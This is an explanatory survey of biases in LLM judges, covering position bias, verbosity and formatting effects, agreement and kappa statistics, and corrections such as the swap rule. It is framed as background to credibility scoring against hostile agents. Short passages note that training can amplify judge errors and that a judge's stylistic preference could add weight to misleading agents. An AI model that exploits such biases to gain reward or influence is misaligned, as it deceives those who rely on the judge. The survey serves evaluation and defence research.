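# Biases of LLM judges, and credibility scoring as a defence against adversarial agents

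## What is an LLM judge, and how is its reliability measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades answers written by another model or a person. It either scores an answer or picks the better of two. Researchers use judges to rank models, companies use them to check their products, and developers train new models on their verdicts. A newer use is to defend a group of models that answer a question together when one of them may be hostile. The judge can help decide how much each answer should count, so any error in its grading passes into the defence. Judges have known biases and can favour the answer shown first, the longer answer, or their own writing.

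*Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He et al., 2024) defines a judge as a model plus a particular prompt template, because the same model can reach different verdicts under different instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gave two small OpenAI models a second prompt with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

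### Why models grade models

Human grading is slow and expensive, especially when it requires an expert. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks taken from real occupations, experts took over an hour on average to grade one comparison. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) put the cost of a model's verdict at about $0.001 to $0.015.

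*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three uses for these verdicts: evaluating models, improving them, and building datasets. Leaderboards are one example of evaluation. In one of the tests described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares the models' work in pairs, and the results are used to calculate Elo ratings, the system chess uses to rank players by their wins and losses. Quality control is another example, in which a company sets a pass mark and withholds any answer that the judge scores below it.

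In training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, a number that the model being trained learns to increase. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the usual calculation for open-ended tasks. The judge answers true or false to each criterion on a list, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. If three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and third earns 4/6, or 0.67. If the judge wrongly marks the second as met too, the answer earns 1.0, and training reinforces whatever produced the mistake. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore warns that optimisation can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring.

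### Three ways to ask for a verdict

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" and the standard formats go back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers and names the better one, or a tie. In single-answer grading it sees one answer and gives it a score, in their case from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading it also receives a model solution to check against, and this can accompany either of the other formats. A shortened pairwise prompt might read:

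> Compare the two answers to the question below for correctness, relevance and depth. Ignore their order and length. Explain your choice in a few sentences, then finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

One of their examples asks for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Answer A gives $115 and answer B gives $295. GPT-4, acting as judge, correctly worked out the three parts as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and chose B. It found the correct total, $280, when given the question alone, so the answers it was judging had misled it.

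Giving the judge a reference answer reduces this kind of failure. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 6 when they told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem separately and then put its solution in the prompt as the reference.

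When a judge compares answers in pairs, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (20 models make 190 pairs). Scoring each answer separately avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison also prompts the judge to pick a winner even when the two answers are almost equally good. In Yagubyan's tests, the judges often picked one even though their own average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10.

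### Agreement with people, and agreement by chance

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. They collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 85% of the time, and the labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result, for models of 2023, is the origin of the claim that judges reach "over 80%" agreement with people. For the first part of each question, the 85% is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, and with GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 66% of the time, and the labellers agreed with each other 63% of the time.

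Exact agreement, the measure behind these figures, is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It gives credit for luck. Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters actually agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which luck alone would make them agree, given how often each rater uses each label. If the judge and the human each choose A half the time, they agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of items. An observed agreement of 80% then gives (0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6, which means that agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

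Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. If two raters each say "pass" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, so 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of -0.11. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated summaries of court decisions, found 78.6% exact agreement on one quality but a weighted kappa of -0.11. Both agreement and kappa are hard to interpret without the distribution of labels.

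Both measures also treat the human label as correct, which is safer for some tasks than for others. *MKA* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks with factual pass/fail checks, such as whether a computed value is right. People agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts, and the automated rater agreed with people on 96.2%, so the rater disagreed with people on 3.8% of verdicts, compared with 0.2% between people. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, one judge matched a human reviewer about as often as two reviewers matched each other (89.9% and 89.6%, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.75).

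Comparing judges with people needs more care when people disagree more with each other. Studies often score a judge against the median of several human ratings, then compare the result with the agreement between individual raters. That favours the judge, since a median is less noisy than any one person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison fairer by scoring each human rater against the median of the others. On code summaries, commit messages and code readability, the best judges from the original studies all fell below this human baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement. Chehbouni and colleagues also doubt whether the human ratings measure what they should, because researchers often define criteria such as "fluency" vaguely or differently across studies.

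### Random error and bias

Test-retest reliability, or repeatability, is how consistently a judge agrees with itself when it grades the same items again. A judge can disagree with itself because language models usually choose words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Yagubyan ran each of 29 comparisons 50 times per judge at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. The median was only 4% to 6%, so most questions were fairly stable, while a minority came close to a coin toss. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the disagreement may reflect sensitivity to order.

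Repetition cures random error. A majority of 11 votes was enough, on average, to recover the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But that target is the judge's own settled opinion, which may be wrong. Suppose a judge's scores are off by $b$ on average and scatter around that average with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of $n$ independent scores then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

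More runs shrink the second term and leave the first alone. The first term is bias.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) had several models mark student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. GPT-6 Sol's marks were 48.1 points lower than the assistants' on average, and its mean absolute error was also 48.1. These figures can match only if practically every mark was too low, so re-marking the projects would not help. Part of the gap may arise because the models used a slightly modified rubric and had no report of how the code ran. How much such a bias matters depends on what the marks are for. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41.2 points too low on average, which would fail most of the class, but its marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' (0.74), so it ranked the students better than the other models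 did.

Noise can also hide bias. Wei and colleagues model a judge that has a settled preference but reverses it at random with probability $q$. If its settled verdicts are right with probability $a$, its observed accuracy is $a(1-q) + (1-a)q$, and solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - q}{1 - 2q}$$

With a flip probability of $q = 0.1$, an observed accuracy of 74% corresponds to an underlying accuracy of 80%. Flipping also reduces the difference in accuracy between the two answer orders, so a noisy judge looks less biased than it is.

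Some teams try to measure a judge's reliability without correct labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested several statistics borrowed from educational testing. One of them, a coefficient of internal consistency, was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so it mostly reflected the set of answers. Comparing the verdicts with correct labels showed that the judge was lenient, which the coefficient had not revealed. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

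### A test of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the broadest test of these measures. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers. The judges worked on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, labelled for human preference; 350 from JudgeBench, labelled for objective correctness; and 2,981 from RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The researchers measured agreement with the labels, repeatability over three to five runs, and bias, all at temperature 0, the least random setting.

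Six of the 21 judges show the pattern. Position bias in the table is how far the first answer's win rate is from one half, so a neutral judge scores 0. It was measured on MT-Bench with the answers shown in both orders.

| Judge | Exact agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
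| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.888 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 points below exact agreement for every judge. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, accounts for only part of this gap. If the three labels were equally likely, Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77, but its kappa was 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the exact-agreement figure leaves out and kappa appears to include. Under the same assumption about chance, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67% raw agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues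 found for GPT-4 when they counted ties. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was only about 10 points. The familiar figure of 80-odd percent is therefore misleading largely because it excludes ties.

The ranking of the judges also depended heavily on the benchmark. The abstract gives the largest move as 14 places, but in the full results Llama 3.3 70B drops 15, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. The kappas of all 21 judges fall between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, so small differences there move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. The narrow range on MT-Bench does not fully explain Llama's drop, because the model matched human preferences almost as well as the leaders but was poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which is a different skill. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top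 four on all three benchmarks.

Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeatability above 0.95 but also position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B was both the most repeatable judge and the most biased by position. This is possible because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) states more generally, as a formal proposition, that reliability and validity place no bound on each other.

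Validating a judge therefore requires several measurements. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa beside exact agreement, showing each pair in both orders, repeating the test at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. High repeatability should prompt a check for bias before anyone calls the judge reliable. Reports should also state how ties are counted in each figure. Norman and colleagues tested only English text with a single prompt template, and they turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning where possible, so a judge that reasons at length before its verdict could do better or worse.

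### From grading answers to weighting agents

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that looked for false statements in the output of several agents, models that each contribute to a joint result. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted the report itself as a falsehood. Three capable judges repeated the error under the same scoring, which biased the comparison the study was meant to make.

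Credibility scoring gives a judge's verdicts a lasting effect on a team of agents. Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of its next answer, and in the best-known version an LLM judge supplies the signals used to learn the scores. A random misjudgment in one round may cancel out in later ones, but a steady preference for a certain style of answer would keep adding weight to the agents that write that way, including any that are trying to mislead the team.

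## Does the order of the answers change the verdict?

The order of the answers often changes the verdict. The usual test is to show a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. Swapping the answers doesn't change their quality, so a judge that picks a different winner is wrong at least once. In tests from 2026, judges changed their verdict on 8% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the task and the layout of the prompt.

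### Consistency and slot preference

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders and must name a winner each time. On 70 pairs it picks the same answer both times. On the other 30 it reverses itself, choosing whichever answer comes first on 24 pairs and whichever comes second on 6.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, here 70/100 = 0.70. Net first-slot preference is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot both times minus the share on which it picks the second slot both times, here 0.24 - 0.06 = 0.18. A negative value means the judge favours the second slot. A judge whose 30 reversals split 15 and 15 would also have a consistency of 0.70, but its net preference would be zero.

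Some studies instead report how often the first slot wins. It wins one of the two verdicts in each of the 70 consistent pairs and both verdicts in each of the 24 pairs, which makes 70 + 48 = 118 of 200 verdicts, or 59%. That is 9 points above one half, which is half the net preference of 18 points, so figures from studies that use different measures need converting before they can be compared.

A system benefits from always appearing first. Suppose two equally good systems, X and Y, each win 35 of the 70 consistent pairs. If X always appears first, it wins 35 + 24 = 59 comparisons and Y wins 35 + 6 = 41, which gives X an Elo lead of about 63 points from position alone. Even if X were weaker and won only 30 of the consistent pairs, it would still beat Y by 54 to 46 if it always appeared first.

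Random error also causes reversals. A judge with no slot preference that names the wrong winner 10% of the time would reverse itself on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. About half of those reversals would favour each slot, so they would lower consistency without creating a net preference.

### The early findings and a larger study

In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that position bias was strong enough to need correcting. Swapping the answers changed the verdict less often when their scores were further apart. In the same year, Zheng and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favoured the answer shown first. They also renamed the assistants in the prompt and found that one of these judges, Claude-v1, favoured the name "Assistant A" as well.

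Shi, Ma and colleagues (December 2025) ran a much larger study than Soumik's, under the same main title, *Judging the Judges*. It covers 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations. Eight of the tasks come from MT-Bench and 14 from DevBench, a software design benchmark. The judges compared each model's answer with a fixed baseline answer, written by an older open model for MT-Bench and by a human for DevBench.

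The study uses three metrics. Repetition stability is the share of identical runs that return the most common verdict. Position consistency is defined as above. The third, preference fairness, runs from -1 (always the first slot) to 1 (always the second). Its formula weights each count of reversals by its share of all reversals. With $f$ pairs going to the first slot twice and $s$ to the second slot twice, the raw score is

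$$s \cdot \frac{s}{f+s} - f \cdot \frac{f}{f+s} = \frac{s^2 - f^2}{f+s} = s - f$$

The weights cancel, so preference fairness equals the net preference for the first slot with its sign reversed. The judge in the example would score -0.18. The table gives some of the results, with the sign changed to match the definition used here. Llama 4 Scout was one of seven models outside the main 15.

| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Net first-slot preference, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Net first-slot preference, DevBench |
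|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | -0.02 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | -0.01 | 0.76 | -0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | -0.18 | 0.23 | -0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | -0.05 | 0.12 | -0.88 |

A judge that shows little position bias on one benchmark can show a strong bias on another. Llama 4 Scout was almost neutral on MT-Bench, but on DevBench it chose the second answer in both orders on nearly 90% of pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no measurable preference on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second answer on DevBench.

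Random variation between runs explains only part of the order effect. GPT-4's repetition stability on MT-Bench was 0.97 over three runs per question. With two possible verdicts, that much variation would reverse the verdict on about 6% of pairs, but GPT-4 reversed its verdict on 18% when the order of the answers was swapped.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges became less consistent as the answers came closer in quality. They measured the quality gap by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, counting ties and reversals as half a win. Some of the relationship therefore comes from the measure itself, because reversals pull the win rate towards 50%. If a judge's consistency is 0.4, at least 60% of the pairs count as half-wins, so the win rate must fall between 30% and 70% however different the answers are. The finding is still plausible, because Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern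 when they measured the gap by the difference in scores. Norman and colleagues' results add indirect support, as the median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

The choice of judge also affects consistency. In regressions by Shi and colleagues, the quality gap and the choice of judge explained similar amounts of the variation in consistency on MT-Bench, while the choice of judge mattered far more on DevBench. Answer length made very little difference on either.

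### Why the 2026 results disagree

Soumik gave five models 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. No model's net preference for either position exceeded 0.04, and Soumik called position bias negligible. The two most biased judges in the test by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) and Qwen 3 8B (0.192), would have net preferences of magnitude 0.25 and 0.38 if every verdict named a winner. Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had four models compare definitions from dictionaries and from the models themselves. The judges chose the first definition in 65.7% of 8,000 comparisons, which is a net preference of 0.31 if there were no ties and each source appeared equally often in each position.

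A fourth result, that judges nearly always pick "A" in pairwise tasks, no longer stands. It came from an early version of *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of how judges respond to rewording, and Soumik cites it as true of eight judges out of nine. That version put the correct answer first in every pair, so a perfect judge would also have picked "A" every time. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) withdrew it and rebuilt the benchmark with both orders. The median rate of choosing "A" across 25 judges is now 51.8% when they pick the more relevant of two passages and 50.4% when they pick the better of two responses. The highest rate for any judge on either task is 60%.

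Much of the remaining conflict between Soumik's findings and those of Norman and colleagues comes from the use of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that their judges always called two identical answers a tie, even though they had strong position bias on other pairs. An identical pair mainly tests whether the judge can recognise a copy. Soumik's results on 400 MT-Bench pairs support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had both looked neutral on identical answers, but when Soumik counted disagreement between the two orders as a tie, ties rose from 3% to 14% of verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o.

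Norman and colleagues' handling of ties may also inflate some of their figures. If every verdict names a winner, the first slot's win rate can differ from one half by at most half the share of pairs whose verdict reverses when the answers are swapped. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs, so the difference should be at most 0.039, but its reported position bias is 0.057. Ties probably explain the excess, because they reduce the first slot's share of wins even when the judge is neutral. They are unlikely to explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported bias of 0.125. With no slot preference, it would need to call 25% of pairs a tie to reach that figure, and it called only 4% a tie in Soumik's MT-Bench sample.

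Forced choice is another possible cause, since a judge that cannot decide may choose by position. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, matched the summaries for length, and gave four judges 1,200 pairs in both orders. They tried placing the article before the summaries and after them. Under forced choice, the judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order was swapped.

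Adding an "Equal" option reduced outright reversals in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, but many judges now called a pair equal in one order and named a winner in the other. When both kinds of disagreement are counted, the judges became less consistent in six of the eight combinations. With the article first, DeepSeek V3.1 used the new option on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%, so merely offering a tie had changed how it chose between A and B.

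Forced choice also does not always produce a large slot preference. Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed only "A" or "B", and most of their judges chose each about equally often. This may be because their pairs had clearer winners. In the relevance task, for example, human assessors had marked one passage as fully relevant and rejected the other. But Bellibatlu and colleagues did not vary how clear the winner was, so this explanation is untested.

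Zarei and colleagues found a much larger effect from the layout of the prompt, as their forced-choice results show.

| Judge | Consistency, article first | Net first-slot preference, article first | Consistency, summaries first | Net first-slot preference, summaries first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.67 | -0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | -0.07 | 0.54 | -0.26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.51 | -0.32 |
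| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.76 | -0.01 |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes first and the second when the article comes last. Moving the article changed DeepSeek V3.1's strong preference for the first summary into a preference for the second. A statement such as "this model favours the first answer" may therefore be true of only one prompt.

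Results for individual models also vary between studies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reported 908 order-dependent verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries from the SummEval dataset. In 794 of them, the model chose the answer in the second slot in both orders, and in one it chose the first slot both times. Norman and colleagues found that the same model's first-slot win rate on MT-Bench was only 4.1 percentage points from 50%. The studies used different tasks and prompts, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the prompt.

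It is still unknown whether the wording of the instructions changes which slot a judge prefers. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording reduced a judge's agreement with itself by 4.5 points when it chose between responses and by 3.4 points when it chose between passages. These figures exclude the disagreement that repetition alone produced. They did not test whether particular wordings push judges towards one slot.

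The effect of similarity between the answers also needs a better test. Zarei and colleagues found that reversed pairs were barely more alike than consistent ones, with average similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868 (1 means identical in direction). This does not contradict Shi and colleagues, because nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases and two similar texts can still differ in quality. Dictionary definitions of the same word are also likely to be similar, which could help explain the high figure from Piaget and colleagues, but nobody has tested that either.

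### The swap rule

The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. An answer wins the comparison if it wins both times, and the result is a tie if the verdicts disagree. In the example of 100 pairs, X and Y would each have 35 wins, with 30 ties between them. Counting a tie as half a win gives both systems 50 points, and neither gains from appearing first.

The rule doubles the number of calls to the judge and produces more ties. Whether the extra ties are a problem depends on the data. In Soumik's sample from MT-Bench, people had called 24% of the pairs a tie, and the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them from 63.5% to 68.2%. The gains for the other four judges were smaller and could be due to chance. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, the rule lowered agreement for all five judges, by amounts ranging from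 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 11.1 for GPT-4o.

Soumik attributes the drop to the rule discarding correct verdicts, but most of those verdicts were correct by luck. When one answer is better and the judge reverses itself, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. A single call in a random order gets half of such pairs right, while the swap rule gets none because it calls them ties, which count as errors. This scoring would produce roughly an 11-point drop if GPT-4o reversed itself on 22% of pairs. Giving half credit for ties would remove most of the loss, but Soumik decided against it because systems that use a judge often need a definite verdict.

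The rule also loses information, because it records the same tie whether the judge found two answers equally good in both orders or picked the first slot twice. A judge that always chose the first answer would produce only ties and could seem cautious, so any report that uses the rule should also give the reversal rate. The rule can also hide real differences between systems. If X had the better answer in 20 of the 30 reversed pairs, it should have 35 + 20 = 55 points, but the rule gives it 50.

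Verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped rarely contradict each other. Zarei and colleagues checked sets of three summaries of the same article for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles appeared in at most 1.7% of the sets where all three comparisons had a consistent winner. But with DeepSeek V3.1 and the article first, only 117 of 800 sets had three consistent winners, so requiring consistency left most sets without a full ranking.

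A statistical model can use the reversed verdicts instead of turning them into ties. *DIAL* (2026) describes how the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate strength from paired contests, can include the effect of order. In a simple version, the probability that X beats Y when X appears first is

$$P(X \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_X - \theta_Y + \beta)}}$$

Here $\theta_X$ and $\theta_Y$ are the strengths of the two systems, and $\beta$ is the advantage of the first slot. When Y appears first, $\beta$ changes sign. If two systems are equally strong and the one shown first wins 59% of the time, $\beta$ is ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. Using a single $\beta$ assumes that order affects every pair equally, which is doubtful because the effect varies so much with the task and the layout.

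Judges are less consistent when they compare more than two answers at once. Shi and colleagues also asked four judges to pick the best of three answers, using three orders so that each answer appeared once in every position. On the same benchmark, consistency fell from 0.76 with pairs to 0.68 with three answers for GPT-4o, and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Under this scheme, a judge choosing among answers from five agents would need five calls per question, and an agent would have to win all five to count as a consistent winner.

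## Do judges reward length and formatting?

Judges often prefer longer answers. Since longer answers often contain more, verbosity bias is only the part of that preference that the content does not justify. Two of three judges tested in 2023 preferred obviously padded answers almost every time. Judges released in 2026 tend to mark padding down, at least when they are instructed to ignore length. Formatting can matter more than length. Four of five judges tested in 2025 clearly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain paragraphs.

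### Why a preference for length can be reasonable

People prefer longer answers too. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, reports that answer length correlates strongly with win rate on MT-Bench, for both the human labellers and GPT-4 as judge. A judge that copied the human votes exactly would therefore also seem to favour longer answers.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators on the same 2,205 pairs of answers, in seven languages. The answers in each pair differed in length by an average of 91 words. Ten of the 12 judges favoured the longer answer more often than the annotators did. This is better evidence of bias than a raw preference for length, but it doesn't show what the judges were responding to. They may value extra detail more than people do.

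Researchers test whether judges reward length by padding or truncating answers. Suppose a 60-word answer gives three reasons for a historical event. Padding restates those reasons in 170 words, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. Truncation removes one reason, so a good judge should prefer the original. Another method leaves the answers unchanged and estimates statistically how the judge would have voted if they had been the same length.

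### Padding and cutting answers

Zheng and colleagues ran an early padding test on 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so that five items became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced CALM, a larger set of bias tests. For 500 mathematics and science questions, they padded the worse of two answers and checked whether the verdict changed. The six judges kept 88.4% to 97.7% of their verdicts. Some verdicts change when a comparison is repeated even without padding, so the effect of padding is the extra share that changed. This ranged from 2 percentage points for GPT-4o to 11 for Qwen2.

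Soumik tested five judges on 50 pairs, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words on average) meant to add no new facts. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs on which it preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one. Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length and checked whether the judges preferred the complete versions.

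| Judge | Preference for longer, minimal prompt | Preference for longer, detailed prompt | Complete answer preferred, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

The detailed prompt asked for scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning, and Soumik ran it with the answers in both orders. The prompt increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, so asking a judge for a more thorough evaluation does not fix verbosity bias.

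The sample is small, with only 50 pairs. Llama's score of +0.44 means that the longer answer won 22 more pairs than the shorter one, while Claude's -0.12 means that the shorter answer won six more, and GPT-4o's -0.04 that it won two more. The margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so under the minimal prompt only the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly differ from zero.

The pairs also have two flaws. In 16 of the 50, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so the direction of the score is right, but the longer answer in those 16 pairs is the original rather than the padded one. The longer answer also came first in 34 pairs and second in 16, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 34/50 - 16/50 = +0.36 even if length had no effect on its choices.

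Parts of the article contradict these corrected scores. One of its four main claims is that all the models preferred the shorter answer on these pairs, but the corrected scores show that three of the five preferred the longer one. The claim is probably left over from an earlier version, which scored verdicts by slot instead of actual length.

The truncation results show that judges detect missing content, but they can't rule out verbosity bias. A judge that always picked the longer answer would get every truncated pair right, and so would one that always picked answer A, because that was always the complete answer. Soumik argues that the truncation results rule out a pure length effect on the padded pairs. That is reasonable for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the complete answer every time but showed no clear preference for padding. The conclusion does not follow for Llama or the two Gemini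 models, which leaned towards the longer answer in both tests.

### Newer judges mark padding down

Ye and colleagues padded only the worse answer, which can hide a judge's bias against padding. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 90 of 100 pairs and penalizes padding. Padding the worse answer might raise that count to 95. Few verdicts change, so the judge looks robust, and it also looks more accurate. Padding the better answer instead might lower the count to 75.

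Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded each answer in turn, using CALM's 500 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, as it had in 2023. The five judges from 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol) were all less likely to choose an answer once it was padded. For each of them, padding the better answer changed more than 5% of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the same comparison was repeated.

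Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, partly because the prompt told the judges to ignore length, but it may also be sound judgment. Both answers in each pair are meant to be correct and complete, and they differ mainly in clarity and coherence. Padding can make an answer less clear, so the better answer may no longer be better once padded. Having people re-judge the padded pairs would settle the question, but nobody did this.

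The prompt may explain part of the difference from Soumik's results, since Soumik's minimal prompt asked only for a verdict with reasons. GPT-4o is the only judge in both studies, and neither tested the 2026 judges without the instruction to ignore length. The results therefore don't show whether the newer models or the instruction made the difference.

### Length differences in ordinary answers

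Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias without changing any answers. On MT-Bench, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no linear relationship. They concluded that length is now a much smaller concern under standard pairwise prompts, but warned against assuming the same for other prompts and tasks.

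Three of Soumik's judges with positive padding scores were also in this test, with correlations of 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.0009 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the padding scores. A padding test measures how a judge responds to filler, even if real answers rarely contain that much of it, while a correlation over real answers measures whether longer answers win more often, for whatever reason. The correlation could be positive for a fair judge if the longer answers were better, and near zero for a judge that rewards extra content but penalises padding.

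Even so, correlations this close to zero are surprising. Human voters on MT-Bench favour longer answers, and the judges agree with most of their votes, so the judges should show some of the same tendency. Part of the gap may come from averaging, because win rates smooth out the noise in single verdicts. The calculation could also have cancelled the effect. Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y and the judge prefers X in both orders. If the length difference is recorded as +100 both times, but the verdicts are recorded as "first" and then "second", the two results cancel out. Norman and colleagues do not specify in their definition how they handled the swapped order, so this is only a possibility.

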